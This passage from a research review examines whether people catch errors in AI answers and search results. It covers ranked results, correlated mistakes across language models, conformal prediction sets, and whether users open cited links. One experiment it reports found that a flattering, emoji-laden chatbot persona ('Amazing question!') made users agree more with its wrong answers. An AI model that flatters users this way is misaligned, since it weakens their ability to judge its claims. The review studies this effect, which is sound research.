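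The researchers estimate that biased rankings could decide an election with an expected margin of up to 2%. They assume that 80% of voters are online, that 10% of those are undecided and that rankings shift the undecided by 25% (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02). The estimate holds only if the shift lasts until people vote and nothing else they read reverses it.

These experiments measure influence, not missed errors, but they allow a rough comparison between formats. In a later experiment by Epstein and colleagues, a biased list without an answer box increased votes for the favored candidate by 44.1%, about as much as a single spoken answer from their simulated Alexa (43.8%). The two groups of voters had different information, but the results show no sign that people resisted a one-sided list better than a one-sided answer.

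### Searching to check the news

Teachers and technology companies often advise people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested that advice in five experiments with popular news articles, most of them two or three days old. Professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. Participants judged the articles with or without encouragement to search first.

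In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. The same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
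| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. As in 1, with software recording the searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, people believed about 36% of the false articles when they searched and about 30% when they did not.

The last column matters because searching also made people believe more true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true and false articles rose by roughly similar amounts, so searching seems mainly to have made people readier to accept what they had read. In signal detection terms, this is a change in response bias more than in discrimination. In the other three experiments, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, which suggests that people became worse at telling them apart.

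In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed theirs to "false or misleading".

### Why the results confirmed the story

Aslett and colleagues think the cause is low-quality results. Many false stories fall into data voids, topics on which search engines can find little reliable information. Unreliable websites often reuse one another's stories, while mainstream outlets may never cover them and fact-checks take days or weeks to appear. A search can then return several pages that seem to corroborate the article but all repeat the same claim.

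In the fifth experiment, the software recorded the first ten Google results each person saw. When people searched about false articles, 38% got at least one result from an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about true ones. People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched, but those who saw only very reliable news sites were not.

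People's search terms also mattered. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. This was partly because they found the original article, which then seemed to be confirmation of its own claims. With the original excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

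One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable result, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase, so people who copied it were mostly searching for other versions of the same story. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to do this.

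This is good evidence that searching can backfire, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers randomly assigned people to search or not, but did not assign the quality of the results. People who got unreliable results may have differed from the others, for example by being more inclined to believe the story before they searched. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis can't establish cause and effect. The software also captured data for only 73% of the searchers' judgments of false articles.

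Other studies found that searching helped. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people answers from LLMs, some accurate and some containing errors. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed Google results, and a third ran their own search. Both groups with search results rated the answers containing errors as less accurate than the first group did. Those who ran their own search also rated the accurate answers as more accurate, so they distinguished the two better.

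The difference probably comes from what the searches could find. Nahar and colleagues used general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, which many reliable websites have answered independently. Searching for a two-day-old false story is much more likely to return copies of it. If this explanation is right, a results list is good for catching a chatbot's mistakes about familiar subjects, but it is a poor way to check a claim that the chatbot picked up from the same websites.

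### Lists of fingerprints and faces

Police fingerprint examiners work with ranked lists. Software compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them is a match. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and moved the true match up or down.

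The position of the true match in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong person's print when it was near the top, sometimes even though the true match was further down. That mistake can implicate an innocent person, which is far more serious than a student clicking on a mediocre web page. But favoring the top of the list makes more sense in ordinary work than it did in the experiment, because the software usually ranks a true match highly.

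Face recognition software produces similar lists. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud by searching a large database of passport photographs for similar faces. Students who reviewed its lists made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% of the lists for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more training and experience, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

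Faces are especially hard because the software lists the people who look most like the applicant, so the wrong options are the ones a reviewer is most likely to confuse with the right one. The officers' results also suggest that practice alone does not help much. Someone who approves a fraudulent application may never learn of the mistake, and so has little chance to improve. The examiners may have done better because of their training, or because people with a talent for recognizing faces are more likely to become examiners.

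### Independent items and shared errors

A list protects its user from an error when its items are independent of one another, at least one of them is right, and the user can tell which. To see why independence matters, suppose five web pages answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The pages could come from five organizations that each investigated the question, or four pages could be copies of the fifth.

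| Chance that | Independent pages | Copied pages |
|---|---|---|
| The top page is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Most of the pages are wrong | 6% | 20% |
| All of the pages are wrong | 0.03% | 20% |

People who go with the majority of pages in a ranked list make far fewer mistakes than people who believe only the top page, provided the pages are independent. If the pages are copies, both groups make the same number of mistakes, and the list looks more convincing than it should because the pages never disagree. Most real lists fall somewhere in between, and users usually can't tell how many of the pages share a source.

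Even when pages are independent, the user may need some way to recognize the right one. In Pogacar's study, the results pages that were mostly wrong always included two correct results, but students rarely acted on them. The caller looking for an advice nurse has an easier task, because the insurers' names show which number to use. Each insurer also publishes its own number, so an error on one page won't necessarily appear on the others.

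## Does showing several answers help, and how many should there be?

An AI system can offer several answers almost as easily as one. A chatbot can write two or three replies to the same question, and an image classifier (software that assigns a label to a picture) can list its highest-scoring labels. The user can compare these answers, but they may all share an error, as web pages can, and the user still has to recognize the right one.

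### Reading two or three passages

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three short passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and wrong ones named Germany. The researchers edited replies from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) so that passages with the same answer were paraphrases of each other. Participants first answered from their own knowledge and could not look anything up.

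The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of their passages.

| Passages | AI's main answer | Switched to it |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | Right | 36 of 38 |
| One, or several that agreed | Wrong | 18 of 19 |
| Two against one | Right | 27 of 38 |
| Two against one | Wrong | 11 of 16 |

When all three passages agreed, 54 of 57 people gave up their own answer. When one passage disagreed with the other two, people switched to the majority answer about as often when it was wrong (69%) as when it was right (71%).

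Among these people, the conflict raised the catch rate from 5% to 31% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 29%. With or without the conflict, d', which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was close to zero. The conflict made people more reluctant to follow the AI but didn't help them see when they should. The groups are small, especially the 16 people who started with the right answer and saw a wrong majority, so the true rates could be quite different.

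Many participants counted how many passages gave each answer. One felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that fitted what they already believed.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well people understood the passages. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were right, disagreement between passages improved the scores of people who read two but had no significant effect on those who read three. The researchers suspect that three passages were too much to read carefully. People also did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong, similar to how people favor the top items in a list of results.

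Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when an AI is right more than about 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. That threshold is their judgment rather than a finding. In simulations based on their results, showing two passages improved comprehension at every AI accuracy level from 50% to 98%, and by more at the higher levels. Two conflicting passages give people no majority to switch to, so the experiment also can't measure how often they switch. All participants answered the same question about Nobel prizes.

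### Why several answers can share a mistake

Lee and colleagues decided which passages would disagree. In a real product, disagreement depends on whether the AI gives a different answer when asked again. An LLM picks its words partly at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different replies, called samples. But every sample comes from the same probabilities. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong majority, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out.

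Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is a fresh draw:

| Chance that one sample is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% |

Taking the majority of a model's answers makes the result more reliable when the model is mostly right, but increases the error rate when it is mostly wrong. The user sees a strong majority in both cases, so they can't tell from the majority alone whether the answer is right.

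Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how often such a majority is right. Students in a graduate computing class had drawn 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than the 52% for all cases. Getting the same reply from GPT-4.1 five times on one of these questions would therefore have given someone little more reason to believe it than a single reply would.

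Current models answer far more of these questions correctly, but their remaining errors may be just as repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that when a model reasons before answering, its errors become more consistent across samples.

Asking a different company's model is a limited check, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some overlap is expected because some wrong options are more tempting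 than others, and people would probably exceed 33% too.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, asking them to judge which of two replies was better. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

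n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than the average model alone. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more varied but its majority vote slightly less accurate.

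Judging pairs of replies differs from answering a user's question, but models share errors on other tasks too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that models answering medical questions in groups of three tended to fail together, and with high confidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from another model family did not make the errors more independent.

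To see what this means for someone who asks a second chatbot, suppose that two models are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions:

| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model contradicts a wrong first answer | 95% | 42% |
| Second model contradicts a right first answer | 5% | 2% |
| Answer is wrong even though both agree | 0.3% | 3% |

Given the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, a user who relied only on disagreement between the two models to notice errors could catch at most 42% of them. Disagreement is still a valuable warning, because it raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 5% to 50%. Agreement is much less informative, lowering that chance only to 3%.

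Majority voting can also discard a right answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. A list of all the different answers would therefore nearly always have contained the right one, but it would help only a reader who could recognize that answer instead of picking the most common one.

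### Lists that grow when the AI is unsure

A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so it can easily produce a shortlist. The simplest method is to show the three likeliest labels every time, but that gives the user two unnecessary options when the AI is nearly certain and perhaps too few when it isn't. Conformal prediction is a method for producing prediction sets, shortlists that grow and shrink with the model's uncertainty. The designer chooses the coverage, meaning how often the set should contain the right label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use a standard version:

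1. Take some calibration cases, for which the right label is known.
2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the right label from 1. The result is the case's score, which is high when the model thought the right label unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Add 1 to the number of cases, multiply by the target coverage and round up. The score in that position is the threshold.
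4. For a new case, show every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.90, and the target coverage is 80%. The cutoff is the eighth score, 0.75, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The system therefore shows every label with a probability of at least 0.25.

| Model's probabilities for three labels | Labels shown |
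|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 2 |

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the right label has an 80% chance of being in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad model's lists must be longer to reach 80%.

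That 80% is an average over many cases and doesn't guarantee the same chance of success in any single case. If the list contains the right label in 95% of 800 easy cases and 20% of 200 hard ones, overall coverage is exactly 80%, but a user with a hard case has a list that probably omits the right label, and may see no sign of this on the screen. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that coverage may fall short for particular groups, such as the cases that receive long lists.

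The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration cases. With only nine calibration cases, the true coverage of a given threshold would typically be about 12 percentage points above or below the target, compared with about one point with 1,000 cases. The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the calibration cases, as they would if a hospital bought a new scanner.

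Finally, coverage describes the list and not the person using it. A set can contain the right label while the user picks another.

### Variable lists and fixed lists

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people do better with prediction sets than with a fixed list of three. Each participant either named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to work alone, 50 to see the AI's top three labels and 50 to see prediction sets. They gave both kinds of list about the same coverage, between 92% and 98% depending on the task, and told participants the figure.

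People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. Neither group was consistently faster.

The variable sets had two advantages that the experiment can't separate. Their length showed how unsure the AI was, and they were shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 labels in the three tasks. When the researchers made the sets for emotions slightly longer, at 2.8 labels on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The variable sets also helped most when they contained just one label, so much of their benefit came from cases in which they gave a single answer.

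No group in the experiment always saw a single answer, but the AI's own accuracy gives a rough comparison. On photographs, people with prediction sets beat the AI's first choice, but so did people working alone. On emotions and names, people with prediction sets were less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted the AI's first choice every time. (The "right" emotion in a Reddit comment is partly a matter of opinion, so some of their mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements.)

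People chose a label from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, almost exactly as often as the sets contained the right label. This match doesn't show that people knew when to distrust the sets, because someone who rejected 8% of the emotion sets at random would produce the same figure. On some objects that the AI recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with prediction sets did worse than people without help, so they clearly missed some of its errors. They missed them even though they saw the correct answer after every response, which most users of AI never do.

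### When the list is long or the picture is strange

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included a single-answer group. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs from a choice of 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no AI, a quarter saw its top label, a quarter saw its top ten and a quarter saw a prediction set with a target coverage of 95%. The single labels and lists of ten came with the model's probabilities, but the prediction sets did not. Everyone could search all 1,000 labels and choose one that the AI had not suggested.

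Four of each person's photographs were ordinary. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, frost or snow, so that they were unlike the pictures used for calibration.

Overall, the number of labels hardly mattered. People were right 63% of the time with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set, compared with 41% without AI. But these averages hide large differences between kinds of photograph:

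| Photographs | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 56% | 65% | 74% | 8 |
| Distorted, easy | 90% | 86% | 80% | 17 |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 17% | 36% | 45% | 30 |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 41% | 30% | 51% | 91 |

On easy photographs the AI's first label was always right, so longer lists only added wrong labels that people could choose. Prediction sets helped on hard photographs, though the uncertainty ranges in the first row overlap. Set size also mattered. People with prediction sets were right only 53% of the time on ordinary hard photographs for which the sets averaged about 51 labels.

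The third row comes close to measuring a catch rate. It covers only photographs for which the AI's top label was wrong, so anyone who saw only that label and still answered correctly had caught and corrected an error. People did this 17% of the time. People without AI labeled the same photographs correctly 24% of the time, so seeing a wrong answer seems to have made the right one harder to find.

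The fourth row is less favorable to lists. The AI's top label was right for one photograph in ten, and its top ten labels included the right one for two in ten. People without AI were right 52% of the time. Seeing one label reduced that to 41%, and seeing ten reduced it to 30%. A list without the right answer lowered accuracy more than a single wrong answer did, much as a mostly wrong results page misled Pogacar's students.

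Participants' accounts of how they worked suggest a reason. About 60% of those who saw one label said they looked through the full set of labels for a better match, compared with 23% of those who saw ten and 28% of those who saw prediction sets. People who see a single implausible label know they have to look elsewhere, but when they see a list they may settle for the least implausible item on it.

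The prediction sets avoided this problem by including enough labels to contain the right one for nine in ten photographs. But people who had 91 labels to read did no better than people without AI.

People also failed to choose right answers that were on the screen. When people with prediction sets gave a wrong response to an ordinary photograph, the right label was on display 60% of the time. For people with ten labels, the figure was 80%. These are shares of wrong responses, not of all responses. Zhang and colleagues report them while discussing hard photographs and don't make clear whether they cover the easy ones too. Both kinds of list contained the right label for at least 90% of the ordinary photographs, so most mistakes could be expected to be of this kind. When the right label was already on display, the remaining difficulty was recognizing it, and a longer list would not have helped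 with that.

The mix of photographs was also artificial, because the researchers balanced easy and hard ones and distorted three quarters of them. In ordinary use, far more of an accurate AI's cases would be easy, so the single label would look better on average.

### Making people choose from the list

If people often do badly when they reject a list, a system could require them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 people who sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories such as dogs, boats and clocks. Some could choose only from the prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and pick a different label. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

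People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could answer outside it, at every coverage level that gave good results. The researchers explain that people rarely used the extra option well. They gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right label more often than they found the right label when the set lacked it. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm of the extra option, because some of those wrong answers were labels inside the set, a mistake that forced choice doesn't prevent. The overall difference in accuracy is unaffected.

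Forced choice achieves this by making some errors impossible to catch. When the right label is missing from the set, the person has to pick a wrong one, however obvious the mistake, and when the set has only one label, they have nothing to decide.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, examine the harm that prediction sets can cause. They count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. To estimate harm, they assume that removing wrong options never turns a right choice into a wrong one. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the set leaves out the right label and the person would have chosen that label alone.

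In this invented example, someone labels 1,000 pictures, and the sets have 95% coverage:

| | Right label in the set | Right label missing | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Right when working alone | 730 | 30 | 760 |
| Right when forced to choose from the set | 850 | 0 | 850 |

The system prevents 120 mistakes and causes 30. Average accuracy reflects only the net gain of 90, so a designer who looked at nothing else would miss the 30 mistakes caused by the system.

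Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that removed any options caused some harm, and that the most accurate setting harmed more than one case in 100, which some designers might not accept. Their method lets a designer set a limit on harm and finds coverage levels that keep harm within it on average. But it counts all mistakes as equally serious, even though ruling out the right diagnosis matters much more than calling a dog a cat. A doctor who can see that the list is wrong also needs a way to say so.

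Researchers can't check whether the assumption about removing options holds for a particular person, because nobody can make the same decision for the first time both with and without the list. They can only test a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with shorter sets that still contain the right label. This weaker version held in the experiment with noisy pictures, except on the easiest ones.

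### How long should the list be?

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also gives the user more wrong ones to choose. If people always choose from the list,

accuracy = c × h

where c is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer and h is the share of those cases in which the user picks it. For someone who accepts a single answer every time, h is 100%, so accuracy is just the AI's own. A list of three beats that only if h exceeds the AI's accuracy divided by the coverage of the list.

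Cresswell and colleagues report the figures needed to work this out for their three tasks:

| Task | AI's first label right | Right label in top three | AI's errors that the list could correct | h needed to beat the single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.3% | 95.0% | 70% | 88% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 83% | 71% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 81% | 93% |

A list of three gives users a chance to correct between 70% and 83% of the AI's errors, but also a chance to replace right answers with wrong ones. On emotions, people shown three labels were right 55.4% of the time. They picked the right label in only about 59% of the cases in which it was on the list, and they needed 71% to match the accuracy of the AI's first label. People also did worse than the AI's first label on names, but they did better on photographs.

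Lists become harder to justify as AI improves, as the last column shows. If the first answer is right 99% of the time and the top three contain the right one 99.9% of the time, users have to choose correctly in more than 99% of cases just to match the accuracy of always taking the first answer. This supports Lee and colleagues' advice to show one answer when the AI is very accurate, at least where a rare error isn't especially harmful.

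Cresswell's participants were not told which label the AI rated highest. Showing this would help users keep the AI's right answers, but they may then take the top item and ignore the rest.

Expertise should help too, because experts are better at recognizing the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jain and others of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions based on a patient's history and photographs. Doctors and nurses who used the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is encouraging for shortlists in medicine, but the study compared using the tool with working unaided, so it does not show that several suggestions were better than one.

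For people choosing among labels, the evidence favors a list that is usually very short, with one label when the AI is confident and two or three when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing no predictions may be better when the list would need dozens of labels.

Written answers are harder because there is no fixed set of labels to build a prediction set from. Lee and colleagues propose generating many replies, grouping those that give the same answer, and showing one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the percentage of replies that gave that answer. The second passage could help by giving the reader a reason to look further. The percentages might do more harm than good, because GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on a wrong answer in Ding's data.

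The advice-nurse question is easier, because the caller can choose by insurer. The list should have one phone number for each insurer the caller might plausibly have. Four samples from one chatbot would make a much worse list, because they could easily all give the same wrong number.

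## Do people check the sources they are given?

A chatbot that gives someone the number of an advice nurse can merely claim a source, as in "according to your insurer", or add a link that the person can open. The link supports the answer only if the page gives that number for the person's own plan, and audits of AI Overviews found that cited pages often don't support the text.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for claimed sources and links in 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots. Each exchange was a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or had agreed to let researchers use them. In 368,644 exchanges, the chatbot had said something the user could check and the user's message engaged with it. These are the shares of that group:

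| | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|
| Reply invoked outside authority, such as research or experts | 31.9% |
| Reply contained a written web address | 1.33% |
| User asked for support or disputed the reply | 28.7% |

Appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by 24 to one, and replies that made such appeals were hardly more likely than others to contain an address (a correlation of 0.03).

The first two figures are rough. Software found the appeals to authority by matching phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only 67% were genuine. Applying that rate would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, though the software may also have missed some. The 1.33% is probably too low, because the saved conversations can leave out links that people saw on the screen. Even Perplexity, an AI search engine that normally lists its sources, had a rate of only 0.5%.

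The 28.7% covers only users who wrote again after a reply, so it doesn't show that users question more than a quarter of what they could check. It leaves out everyone who stopped writing, whether they were satisfied or went to look elsewhere. The data also don't include clicks, so someone who opened a source and then carried on with the conversation counts as accepting the reply. The labels don't record whether users were right, so a user who "corrects" a right answer counts as disputing it, just like one who catches an error.

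The questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the replies. Some of these users may have been unusually suspicious, while others may have had a chatbot that kept getting something wrong.

Users were more likely to question or dispute replies that contained a web address. Links may encourage scrutiny, but people who already doubt a chatbot are also more likely to ask it for links.

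### Web search one click away

Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question was shown with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Its answers included working links, and a button below them opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other source.

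The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a territory. The right answer at the time was Suriname.

The paper's statistical models imply roughly these rates for a typical participant and question:

| Chatbot's answer | Chose the chatbot's answer | Chose the right answer |
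|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong | 44% | 23% |

These are estimates from the models, not counts of people, so they could be off by several points. They give a catch rate of about 56% and a false alarm rate of about 30%, for a d' of roughly 0.7. But people who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one. On about a third of the questions the chatbot got wrong, they chose one of the two other wrong options.

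People were consistent in whether they checked. On all six questions, the same 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 people never did. When asked afterwards how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 people said they always checked. Most said it depended, for example on whether the answer sounded wrong.

Yet people were about as likely to open an outside page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They did look further when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief made them reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere.

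Hardly anyone used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of the non-AI pages people opened, or roughly 20 pages across 1,194 answers. Searching took only one click and the researchers had encouraged it, so people might use the links more if there were no search button. Ignoring the links may have been sensible, because pages found through a fresh search are more independent of the chatbot than pages it selected.

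### Does a second AI help?

In the same experiment, people who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summaries, answered correctly more often, but people who opened more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search.

But this is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves whether to consult another AI. Those who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, yet the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. People who seek out a second AI may be more careful, or better at this kind of question. But participants may also have consulted more sources on the hardest questions, which would hide a real benefit.

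The correlation was also significant only when the first chatbot had answered correctly. So there is little sign that a second AI helped people catch errors, which fits the evidence that different models make many of the same mistakes.

The web search result is also hard to interpret because the researchers took the wrong options from common but misleading search results. People who check also need to judge what they find. People more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

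The chatbot's manner may have mattered too. Half of the participants used a warm version that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" These participants agreed with wrong answers significantly more often than those who used the neutral version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, without making its errors especially hard to notice.

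### Asking the same chatbot again

In Yazan's experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send the chatbot a message. Some may have been using it to check its own answer. Biswas and Lin count asking "Are you sure?" as checking too, although the question goes to the same system that made the claim.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip with help from GPT-4. The researchers planted plausible false information in the model's replies and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work. Participants could use a search engine on the same screen.

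People who passed on more of the false information tended to skip reading the task at the start, copy and paste whole sections, and keep going back to the model's reply. They moved around the page less precisely, going to parts that were easy to find. Some hesitated over a false claim and asked the model a follow-up question, but still accepted the claim. People who passed on less of it read the task carefully at the start and often edited what they pasted.

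Liu and colleagues propose that a product could watch for these signs and prompt people to check only when they seem to need it. But the behavior may not cause the errors, since someone who knows little about a subject has more reason to copy and may also miss more mistakes. The experiment also encouraged reliance, because participants had to use the model, had limited time and could have lost some pay if they did not take part seriously.

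The people who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong, which many participants in other experiments never did. Their mistake was to ask a source likely to repeat the claim. An LLM may well correct itself when asked, but repeated samples from the same model often contain the same wrong answer.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of links by adding them to only some answers. The 308 participants each answered eight questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages.

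Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one meant choosing the right one:

| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d' means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

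Links improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, raising d' by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Explanations mainly raised c, the tendency to accept answers, as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation also removed part of the benefit of links. People caught 32% of errors with links alone and 23% with links and an explanation.

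The catch rates are still low, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. People opened links for 25% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones, so they didn't check wrong answers more often. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thinking aloud opened sources far more often, 64% of the time, probably because people check more when they know someone is watching.

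People corrected 37% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened a link, 24% when links were available but they didn't open them, and about 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

Even after opening a link, people accepted 63% of wrong answers, perhaps partly because of how the researchers found the links. For each wrong answer, they asked Perplexity why it was correct and kept three of the sources it listed. These pages tended to be accurate, but they may not always have contradicted the answer in an obvious place.

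Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could catch the error without opening a link. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the questions they answered.

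### Links as reassurance

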